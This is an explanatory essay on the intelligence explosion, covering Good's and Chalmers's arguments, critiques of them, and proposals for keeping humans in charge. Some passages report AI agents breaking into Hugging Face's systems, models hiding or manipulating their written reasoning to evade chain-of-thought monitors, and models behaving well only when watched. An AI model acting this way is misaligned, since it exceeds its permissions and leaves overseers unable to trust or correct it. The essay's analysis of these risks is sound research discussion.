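# The intelligence explosion and whether humans can remain its drivers

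## What an intelligence explosion is and what it would mean to drive one

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. The term comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British mathematician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected that such a machine would design a better one and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

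Later writers use the term more loosely or more strictly than Good did. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for a speed-up caused by AI that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Certain equations have this property, but real growth usually bends into an S-shaped curve long before then, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). For a case that could actually happen, Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI systems are enough to make progress speed up even if outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stop growing. This condition holds the number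 of human researchers constant, not at zero, so the idea of an explosion with people still at work inside it is at least coherent.

The process behind an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build their own. The system that improves can be larger than a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a distributed research system of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers, in which the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise treats researchers and agents as parts of one improving system and counts human effort separately from machine computation. On this view, the self-improving system is something like a whole laboratory, and one can ask where people fit in it.

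Humans can be involved in nearly every part of the loop in which AI improves AI, or in none of it. Genewein and colleagues count modest tools as weak forms of the loop, such as programs that search for better network designs or help to lay out chips, while people do most of the rest. At the other extreme, an AI system designs and develops its successor with no human help. Anthropic uses the term in this sense in *When AI builds itself* (2026). In August 2026, Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that the industry had yet to reach the full version.

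*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sets out a useful scale based on who checks whether a change is an improvement. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews each change. With a human "on the loop", an automatic signal such as a test suite scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them had a human on the loop. However, the survey could cover only published work, and the leading companies publish only part of what they do.

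Being able to automate a job is also different from having automated it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company might keep employing human researchers after AI could replace them at equal cost, because new methods spread slowly or regulation requires it.

### Building a model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers, which a computer adjusts little by little until the model does well on its training data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the research and development into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing what comes back. If the main training run counts as a step of its own, there are five:

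1. Choosing ideas. Somebody decides what is worth trying: a technique that might improve performance, say, or a guess about why a model behaves oddly.
2. Writing code. The idea becomes a program, usually along with a set of data to train or test on.
3. Running experiments. Researchers try the idea out, often on a small model because that is cheap. Larger experiments run across many machines, and somebody or something has to watch for failures.
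4. Training. The ideas that worked go into one big run, which can take three months or more. Keeping it healthy involves rules of thumb and repairs on the fly.
5. Judging results. The developers test what the new model can do and how safe it is, decide which findings to believe, and decide whether to release it. What they learn feeds the next round of ideas.

The generation time is how long one full round takes, and a human step is any part of the round that has to wait for a person. Human steps are currently mostly at the start and end of the round. AI agents, models that can use tools and work through a task over many actions, now write most of the code at the leading companies and run many of the experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy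 a system.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely than the five steps do, into more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task and a person makes the decisions. At 4, AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves. The ratings are Epoch's own judgement. A deeper problem, which Epoch acknowledges, is that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a list of human tasks would miss that progress.

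### Software and chips

Models improve partly through software (better algorithms, data, code and working methods) and partly through hardware (more and better chips). Genewein and colleagues estimate that, each year, better manufacturing has multiplied the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5, growing investment has multiplied spending on hardware by about 2.5, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together and rounded down, these gains amount to a tenfold yearly rise in what they call effective compute. They stress that each figure is uncertain.

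AI can contribute to both routes, but at very different speeds. A laboratory can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas a better chip design helps only after manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. That is why Chan, Winter and colleagues concentrate on an explosion through software alone. Software research also has delays, because even a digital researcher running at superhuman speed must wait for its experiments and training runs to finish.

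The two routes also involve different people. Making more chips requires factories, building sites, power stations and investors, any of which can cause delays. A software loop could run inside a single company, on machines it already owns, where very few people could notice it, let alone slow it down.

### Four roles, and a test

People can have four roles in an intelligence explosion, and one person can have several of them. Some people do the work, such as writing code, fixing crashed training runs and reading results. Others choose directions, which can determine what kind of system results even if it takes only an hour a week. Some decide whether to continue, and may hold back a training run or a release. People can also receive the results, like a patient who takes a medicine that an AI discovered. A driver is someone whose work or decisions affect the pace or direction of the process,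 or whether it stops. Someone who only receives the results is a passive beneficiary.

OpenAI gave an example of the stopping role in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On August 7 it placed further security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the next week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. People had held back one line of work, but the total amount of training hardly changed, so a decision that appears to slow AI development can mostly redirect it.

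One way to test whether people are drivers is to ask whether the pace, direction or stopping point would change if they were removed. Chan, Winter and colleagues come close to this test when they say that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many human researchers today. That seems right, and it makes researchers as a group drivers of the pace today. But it doesn't separate the value of their labour from the value of their judgement, and AI is replacing their labour first.

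A hypothetical laboratory shows how the test works once AI has taken over the labour. It has ten human staff and ten thousand AI agents, and the agents write all the code, run all the experiments and manage the training.

Suppose that every month the agents propose several hundred research projects and the staff pick five. The agents' ranking would favour whatever raises test scores fastest, while the staff prefer models whose reasoning people can follow. Without the staff, the work would continue, perhaps faster, but it would produce a different sort of model. These ten people drive the direction of the research, although they make up about a thousandth of the workforce.

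Now suppose that the agents also pick the proposals, and the staff's only remaining job is to test the newest model on separate machines before each big training run. The run cannot start without their signature. They have refused two of the last forty runs, both of which the laboratory would otherwise have gone ahead with. The staff supply no ideas and almost no work, but they affect where the process stops.

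In the final case, the staff still sign off on each round but no longer have the separate machines. They read a summary written by the agents, cannot check it, and have signed all forty times. Without them, each round would be two days shorter, because the form waits that long on somebody's desk. Removing them would therefore change the pace, so the test should compare them with a timer that waits two days and then approves. The timer would do just as well, so the staff are passive beneficiaries, even though on an organisation chart they look exactly like colleagues who can and do refuse.

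Forty signatures in a row don't show whether the staff would recognise a bad run and reject it, since all forty runs may have been fine. The laboratory could test this by secretly including a run with a deliberate fault.

The test should remove only people's research and decisions, and leave the electricity and chips in place. If everyone on Earth vanished, the power would fail and the laboratory would stop, however little anyone had been contributing to its research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly allows that even highly autonomous self-improvement may still depend on human infrastructure and resources.

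### Which humans

Even in the version where the staff choose the projects, only ten people are driving. Nearly everyone else has as little control as if the laboratory ran itself. A government could have the power to license or forbid training runs, and then the drivers would include officials and, less directly, the people who can vote them out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues see automation as shifting control towards the smaller group, because a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people inside it who might object. OpenAI says that highly capable AI must be "democratically governed", which refers to a far larger group than its own staff. Whether humans can remain the drivers may well depend on whether "humans" means a few dozen employees or the world's eight billion people.

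Driving is also different from being in control. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using informed control to get the outputs one wants. Someone can change the pace of a process without understanding or controlling it. Several companies in a race all add to its speed, but none of them sets it, and Anthropic argues that if one laboratory paused alone, the main effect would be to change who was in front. Benefiting is different from both driving and control. A patient can gain from a new medicine without driving the research behind it, and an engineer may work hard on a system that makes engineers unnecessary.

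There are four main proposals for keeping humans in charge of an intelligence explosion, or at least ensuring that they benefit from it. One is to hand the work to machines that serve human aims, as Good suggested in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). This depends on alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Another lets machines do the work but reserves certain decisions for people by rule, such as which research to pursue and when to stop. A third, co-improvement, is to build AI that does research with people instead of replacing them, so that both get better at it. The most literal proposal is merging, in which machine parts would do some of a person's thinking, in the hope that people could then keep up.

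## Good's argument and the disputes over its premises

### From one machine to an explosion

Good gave a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company issued as a report the following June. It was mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and discussed the intelligence explosion only in the last two paragraphs. Good said that once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, they could have it design a better one, and machines would then take over every problem in science and technology. He thought this could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

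The argument in the 1965 paper has five steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine will be a better designer than any person.
3. People designed the machine, and it designs better than they do, so it can design a machine better than itself.
4. It will actually do so, and so will its successors.
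5. The gains will continue for many generations and come quickly enough to leave human intelligence far behind.

Good put most of this into one sentence. The reasoning in step 3 comes from the philosopher Chalmers, who spelled out in *The Singularity* (2010) what Good had left implicit.

Good argued at length only for step 1. Much of his paper is about how brains store and recall meaning, because he expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that people would train by reward and punishment. He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

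Good's dates were too early. In 1959 he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed 1978, and in the 1965 paper he gave better than even odds for the twentieth century. But a machine that arrives late could still set off an explosion, so the missed dates don't count against the later steps of his argument.

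Step 2 is true by definition, since "all the intellectual activities" includes designing machines. But this broad definition also makes step 1 very demanding. A machine that beat every engineer at designing machines but wrote poor novels wouldn't be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, although it could presumably still start an explosion.

Step 4 infers what a machine would do from what it could do. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answers that such a machine could still gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognisable. This addresses a machine's fear of being replaced, but not the case where its owners forbid further improvements.

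Good gave no argument for step 5 beyond the word "unquestionably". A machine could design a slightly better machine, which could design one that is better by an even smaller margin, and the series could level off not far above human level. Most of the later dispute is about this step.

### What Good left for people to do

In Good's account, people design the ultraintelligent machine and teach it much as they would teach a child. Until it exists, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He didn't think this division of labour was permanent. In chess, he noted, ideas that take imagination for an amateur are routine for a master, so a machine could take over a large part of what looks like imagination. He thought that impressive joint results by about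 1980 would attract the money to build the ultraintelligent machine, which would make the partnership unnecessary.

Good called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", which leaves open that people could still invent things afterward. However, he also predicted in the same paper that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, on principles he didn't try to guess. If so, nothing people invented would affect the next machine, and they would be passive beneficiaries even if they kept inventing.

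The 1962 essay gives people more authority. Good expected medicine and other fields to advance enormously from one month to the next, while human scientists "might have to take a back seat". But simple robots would take orders from people, the main machines would offer political and economic suggestions, and the United Nations would control a single great "oracle". Good didn't explain how officials could tell a good suggestion from a bad one when the machine making it was far more intelligent than they were. If they couldn't, or never refused one, their approval would be a formality.

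Good's remark about the last invention applies only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many writers leave out this condition when they quote him, and Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. The condition is strange because a machine that gives honest instructions for its own control is already largely under control. A machine that isn't docile could give instructions that don't work, and people would struggle to tell, because the machine is by definition better than they are at spotting flaws in a plan. Good's 1959 advice, to give the machines the right aim, avoids this circularity because people can work on the aim before the machine is ultraintelligent.

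The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good never properly defends this claim, though he does estimate what the machine would be worth. He cites an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggests that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he says that "the sign is uncertain", and that the human race might become redundant. His estimate supports the claim that the machine could help people survive, which is much weaker than the claim that they would die out without it.

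Good seems to have changed his mind about survival. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good wrote a short autobiography in 1998 for an IEEE Computer Society award. Writing in the third person, Good says that he wrote the opening sentence during the Cold War and "now suspects" that "extinction" should replace "survival". He says people couldn't stop the machines from taking over because of international competition, and he compares people to lemmings.

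Barrat is the only source for this. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, who had been Good's assistant for decades. Barrat isn't always careful with dates. He puts Good's assessment of the perceptron for IBM in 1960, a year after IBM issued the report. But he quotes the biography directly, which leaves less room for error than recollection. When Virginia Tech reissued the 1965 paper in 2005, the abstract kept the original opening about survival, but a reprint is weak evidence of what Good thought forty years later. Good probably did come to fear extinction. However, "suspects" is weaker than "expects", and he had mentioned extermination as early as 1959, so he was giving more weight to an old worry.

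### Whether each generation can keep up the gains

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that a critic has to say which part fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each premise assumes there are no "defeaters", his term for anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities to create other intelligent systems.

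Chalmers gives two main reasons for expecting human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy what it does. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, and people, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. The step to AI+, or AI more intelligent than humans, depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods of producing intelligence don't produce more of it when people get better at them. Chalmers's example is sexual reproduction. Copying brains more exactly wouldn't give more than human intelligence either. But programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

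The last step, from AI+ to AI++, is Good's explosion. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let G₀ be the designers' intelligence and δ the ratio between the first machine's intelligence and theirs. If the thesis holds, every machine can produce a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, so after n generations intelligence is at least δⁿ × G₀.

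If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation. In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail, the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level. If the gain is instead 10 percent divided by the number of the generation, intelligence has no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase takes around 60 billion billion generations. So an explosion requires both that machines can always design something better and that the improvements stay large.

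Chalmers thinks they plausibly would. A 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities could lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10 percent. He points out that a fairly small gap in design ability between the mathematician Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made, can't show that large gains will last. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both points seem right. The second weakens Good's argument less, because Good required his machine to be better at everything, including design. It also barely weakens a version that Chalmers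 himself offers, which drops general intelligence and needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps create systems with more of that ability.

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recast the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, summarise his definition, under which an explosion happens when putting cognitive resources into improving cognition accelerates the returns on that investment. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in areas including the evolution of human brains and the progress of computer chips and chess programs. He thought the evidence could be read in several ways, and proposed that each side write down a curve of returns and say which past observations would rule it out.

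This question is better than Good's because it has a range of answers. Suppose each unit of improvement enables the system to find k further units. If k is 0.5, an outside push of one unit produces two units in total. If k is 0.9, it produces ten. When k is below 1, improvement dies away unless something, such as human research, keeps pushing. When k is 1 or more, improvement continues by itself. People could therefore remain drivers of the pace even in a loop that multiplied their efforts tenfold. The measure economists now use, r, comes from the same line of thought.

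Thorstad doubts that returns could stay high for long enough. He grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that growth would then accelerate until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so advocates usually have to assume faster growth. Fast growth also often stops. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026, but United Nations projections now show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

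One of Thorstad's main reasons for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. In the United States, the number of approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that the growing difficulty comes from the problems and not the researchers, so replacing people with machines wouldn't remove it.

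He is right about that, but chips kept improving on schedule through that eighteenfold fall because companies put far more labour and money into the research. In an intelligence explosion, machines would supply the extra labour. The fall in productivity is therefore inconclusive unless we know whether the supply of research labour grows faster than the problems get harder, which is what r measures.

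Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine tenths of the work becomes almost instant and the last tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process runs at most ten times as fast. This is a serious obstacle to a thousandfold rise in intelligence within months. But a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of research into one, which is close to what Chan, Winter and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion. Thorstad also accepts that falling productivity may not much threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. His case is much stronger against AI++ than against a few years of very fast progress.

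Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research that found only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks from exponential growth in computing power. However, whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In the Elo system, which rates chess and Go players, every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers saw this difficulty and restricted his argument to measures that fit people's ordinary sense of intelligence, which rules out the most absurd scales but still leaves room for disagreement.

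Thorstad concludes that the growth premise is an extraordinary claim with weak support. That seems a fair judgment of Good, who gave no argument for the premise, and of Chalmers, who gave a short one. But their weak support doesn't show that growth would be slow. Settling that question would take evidence about AI research in particular, which neither of them had.

### What could stop it

Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion was more likely to be stopped by some other obstacle than by a failure of the proportionality thesis. He divided these obstacles, which he called defeaters, into two kinds. Some are circumstances, such as a war that destroys the technology or a shortage of energy. The others, which he judged more likely, are motives. People might not want to build AI+, or might prevent it by law, money or force. The machines might not want to build successors, perhaps because people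 designed them not to.

Because the argument ends "unless people prevent it", it leaves people a large part in the outcome and is compatible with their being drivers until they can no longer prevent it. Chalmers doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely, since a single machine that greatly valued creating better ones might be enough if it came first. He also recalls that when he discussed the subject at West Point, the American military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States wouldn't block such research, because blocking it would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Good expressed the same worry about international competition in 1998.

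Chalmers allows that the improving system could be an enhanced person. He counts a person with computing implants as artificial, so a sufficiently enhanced person could be an AI+ and go on to find further enhancements. But he expects biological brains to limit speed and design, and thinks that enhancement with a biological core would be "at best a first stage" of an explosion.

### Beating any person and beating everyone

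Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", meaning with individual people. But thousands of people design a modern AI model together, dividing up the problems and catching one another's mistakes. A machine could be better than each of them and still achieve less than they do together.

The AI researcher François Chollet centred his objection on this in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. In his view, a brain's abilities depend on its body, upbringing and surroundings, and most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain in language, books, tools and institutions. He argues that no individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own. Civilisation might do so, but it has been improving itself for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. Science, too, seems to advance at a fairly steady rate even though the number of scientists has grown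 enormously. Field and colleagues list Chollet among the critics who think basic constraints or diminishing returns rule out a rapid explosion.

This is a good objection to a story in which one clever program, cut off from the world, rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent. It has less force against an AI system inside a company. Such a system draws on the same civilisation that people do, because it learns from their books and code, uses their tools and can read every new paper. The steady pace of science is another case of ideas getting harder to find while the number of researchers grows. The number of human researchers rose over generations, but AI researchers could multiply far more quickly.

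Chollet's point about individuals does expose a gap in the argument. In step 3, the machine can design something better than itself because it designs better than the people who made it. If a whole research community made it, it has to design better than the whole community, not just better than any one member. Chalmers's formal version has the same problem because the word "us" is ambiguous. He makes "us" the first designer in the series and assumes that we can create a system with more of the relevant ability than we have. If "us" means a typical person, the assumption may come true quite early, but that person couldn't have built the machine. If it means everyone working on AI, the system must have more of that ability than all of them together, and an AI+ need not.

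A machine that did as much research as ten people would outperform any single researcher. But adding one such machine to a field of a thousand researchers would raise the field's output by only 1 percent, barely changing the pace of research.

Copies of the machine could close most of the gap. If the machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity, it is better than each researcher at that researcher's job, including managing the others. Copies could replace the thousand people one at a time, and each replacement should make the field more productive. The resulting community of machines would outperform the human community that built them, and Good's argument could proceed from there.

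This requires a thousand copies and enough computers to run both the copies and the experiments. In 1965 Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of one person would cost about 100 billion dollars, which would make a thousand copies unaffordable. Copying one of today's AI models costs almost nothing, but running each copy is still a significant expense.

Good's 1962 essay suggests that machines might need fewer copies than this. He noted that machines could exchange information directly and act as one, while human committees rely on "the slow medium of speech". But a thousand copies of one model may share the same blind spots, whereas a thousand people with different training make different mistakes and can correct each other. The last few people could therefore be worth keeping even if each is worse than a machine at their own job.

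Good's single threshold thus becomes two. The first is reached when a machine is better than any single researcher, and the second when enough sufficiently different machines are better than the whole field. Between the two, the best designer of AI is a mixed community of people and machines, and people can still affect the pace. This period could be short if computing power is plentiful, but Good's definition gives no reason to think it would have zero length.

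### What the "self" is

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. In a loop without people, an automatic signal has to replace human judgement of whether a change is good. Salvaggio argues that this works where a computer can check the answer. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from training models on such tasks, so this progress doesn't show that the models are improving at everything else they would need to improve themselves.

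This is a practical version of what Chalmers called a correlation obstacle, where one ability may explode without other important abilities improving along with it. Programming could improve very quickly without any improvement in the choice of what to program.

Salvaggio also worries about sameness. AI agents usually run as many instances of one trained model, and a closed loop of them could be like a microphone held too close to its own loudspeaker, which soon produces only a howl. As evidence, Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents had to design a study, run it and evaluate the results without seeing the papers, and the human authors then graded their work. The agents could build the experimental setup but did badly at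 the rest. They didn't use feedback, and they continued with approaches that had obviously failed when they should have started again.

The experiment is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than another coding benchmark would be, because it tests a large part of the research cycle without people. But it tested particular agents at one time, so it doesn't show that later agents will make the same mistakes or that a company's combined system isn't improving rapidly. Salvaggio cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio objects that benchmarks tend to use questions with checkable answers, and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

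These findings are consistent if the improving "self" is the whole laboratory, including its people. The laboratory seems to be improving faster because of its own AI, but the agents in the experiment got stuck when they worked without people. Some of the acceleration may depend on the people who tell the agents when to give up. Good's argument concerns a loop that no longer requires people, so evidence that AI speeds up a laboratory only partly supports step 5.

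### What AI researchers think

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, most of them students, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had 14 main questions. The researchers described how they expected AI to speed up AI research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion and which parts they doubted, whether they thought companies would release such systems, and what risks and remedies they saw.

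Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. But in 16 interviews, researchers expressed some doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds, most often because of limited computing power. Many therefore thought recursive self-improvement was possible and dangerous but weren't sure it would lead to explosive growth.

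Opinion divided roughly by employer. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through step-by-step improvement, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Neither group's view is a neutral reading of the evidence. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies which depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate, and some company researchers acknowledged that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. One academic said that raising such ideas at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

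Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought recognising good ideas was harder than producing ideas, which is close to what went wrong in the experiment Salvaggio describes. One company researcher expected models to learn to judge their own answers well enough that "human time" would stop limiting progress. A professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would then do everything they could to remove them.

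The researchers were also split on whether governments or companies should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if AI crossed them. Some preferred rules that would force companies to report what they were doing. Many expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, though the paper gives different figures for this in its abstract (17 of 25) and its results (half of the 20 who gave a clear answer).

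The study can't show how common any of these views is among AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part, and they looked for participants partly by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions. One person developed the categories, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the answers for the main comparisons. The interviews took place before AI agents wrote most of the code at the leading companies, and some researchers may have changed their minds since.

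Participants also heard a definition of an intelligence explosion in which, past a certain point, the process "no longer requires human intervention". Someone who expected people and machines to produce very fast progress together would have had to either express doubt about an intelligence explosion or accept one that left people out. The interviews therefore provide considerable evidence about whether researchers believe in Good's explosion, but little about whether they think people could keep driving it.

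## Handing the work to machines that serve human aims

Good expected people to drop out of the explosion once machines could design machines. Supporters of delegation think that would be fine, provided the machines pursue human aims. A patient who wants to walk without pain finds a good surgeon and agrees to a hip replacement, but would gain nothing by performing the operation. If machines become better than people at AI research, human researchers would likewise only make the work slower and worse.

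Keeping people in charge also has risks. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, points out that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake". A handover might increase people's effective control over their situation, much as a good surgeon gives a patient more control over whether they walk again.

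In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) says defence is the strongest reason he sees to train much smarter models quickly. He expects people to need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and to stop rogue agents in real time.

The case for delegation has three premises: people can specify the right aims or have machines learn them, each generation of machines passes these aims on to the next, and people can check enough to know that the first two hold. Similar premises hold for hip replacement. The aim is simple, medical schools pass on the profession's standards, and the patient finds out within months whether the new hip works. Other surgeons can also recognize a bad surgeon. In an intelligence explosion, though, the only experts able to judge the newest machine's work might be other machines.

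### What the companies say they intend

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe a future in which machines do most of the research, though neither says it knows how to get there safely. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, and hopes the system could also help solve alignment. But it says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

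In one of three possible futures Anthropic describes, AI systems build their own successors. Computing power then sets the pace, and people mostly oversee and verify the work of an expanding "virtual lab". Anthropic calls this plausible but thinks we are more likely heading for a future in which people still set directions and judge results.

Pachocki says OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't make a great acceleration the right choice for the research community as a whole. His reason is about competition, which differs from the case for delegation because the prospect of a rival handing work to machines first isn't a good reason to hand it over.

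### Getting the aims right and checking them

Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to achieve its goal) from value alignment (whether it holds principles that carry over to unclear or unfamiliar situations). Goal alignment may be enough for delegating a single experiment, but delegating the whole process requires value alignment because the machines would face situations nobody foresaw.

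Companies mainly use two kinds of training to instil values, and Pachocki describes weaknesses in both. One rewards the model for behaviour that fits a written specification, usually as judged by another AI. This works well on average but depends on the training covering the right situations. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that clearly went against the spirit of their training. The other approach builds on what a model learned from its original training data, for example by adding texts that encourage good behaviour. Later training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model may learn to use its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

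Both weaknesses matter for automated AI research, which would involve very hard tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Pachocki says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but he warns that alignment may not keep up with general intelligence.

Even if training worked perfectly, someone would still have to decide whose aims to instil in machines that serve eight billion people who disagree with each other. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives the example of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. If the president gives an order that might be unconstitutional, it is unclear how confident the AI must be that it is before refusing.

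OpenAI checks its models mainly through chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says the company can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki hopes monitors with access to the network's internal activity will help.

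Judging a model by its results can't replace this kind of monitoring. A model that behaves well only because it thinks someone is watching will pass the same tests as a model with good values. The two will behave differently when they believe nobody is watching, and in an automated laboratory they would often be right.

### How an error in aims could grow or shrink

If people get the first machine's aims nearly right, later generations could still turn out well or badly, according to Anthropic. The models might be aligned and skilled enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to halt development if they found none. But the rare misalignment in today's models might compound as they build successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

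A simple model shows what separates these outcomes. Let eₙ be the share of important decisions in which generation n would act against its makers' intentions. The next generation inherits this error multiplied by some number a, and picks up a fresh error b:

eₙ₊₁ = a × eₙ + b

Suppose each generation of machines passes on half the error it inherits and adds 1 percentage point of new error. An error that starts at 10 percent then falls to 6, 4 and 3 percent, and eventually settles at 2 percent. If each generation passes on 90 percent of the inherited error instead, the error stays at 10 percent. If each generation increases the inherited error by a fifth, an error of 1 percent grows to about 6 percent after ten generations and 38 percent after twenty, even with no new error. Whether each generation corrects the error it inherits can therefore matter more than how small the error was at the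 start.

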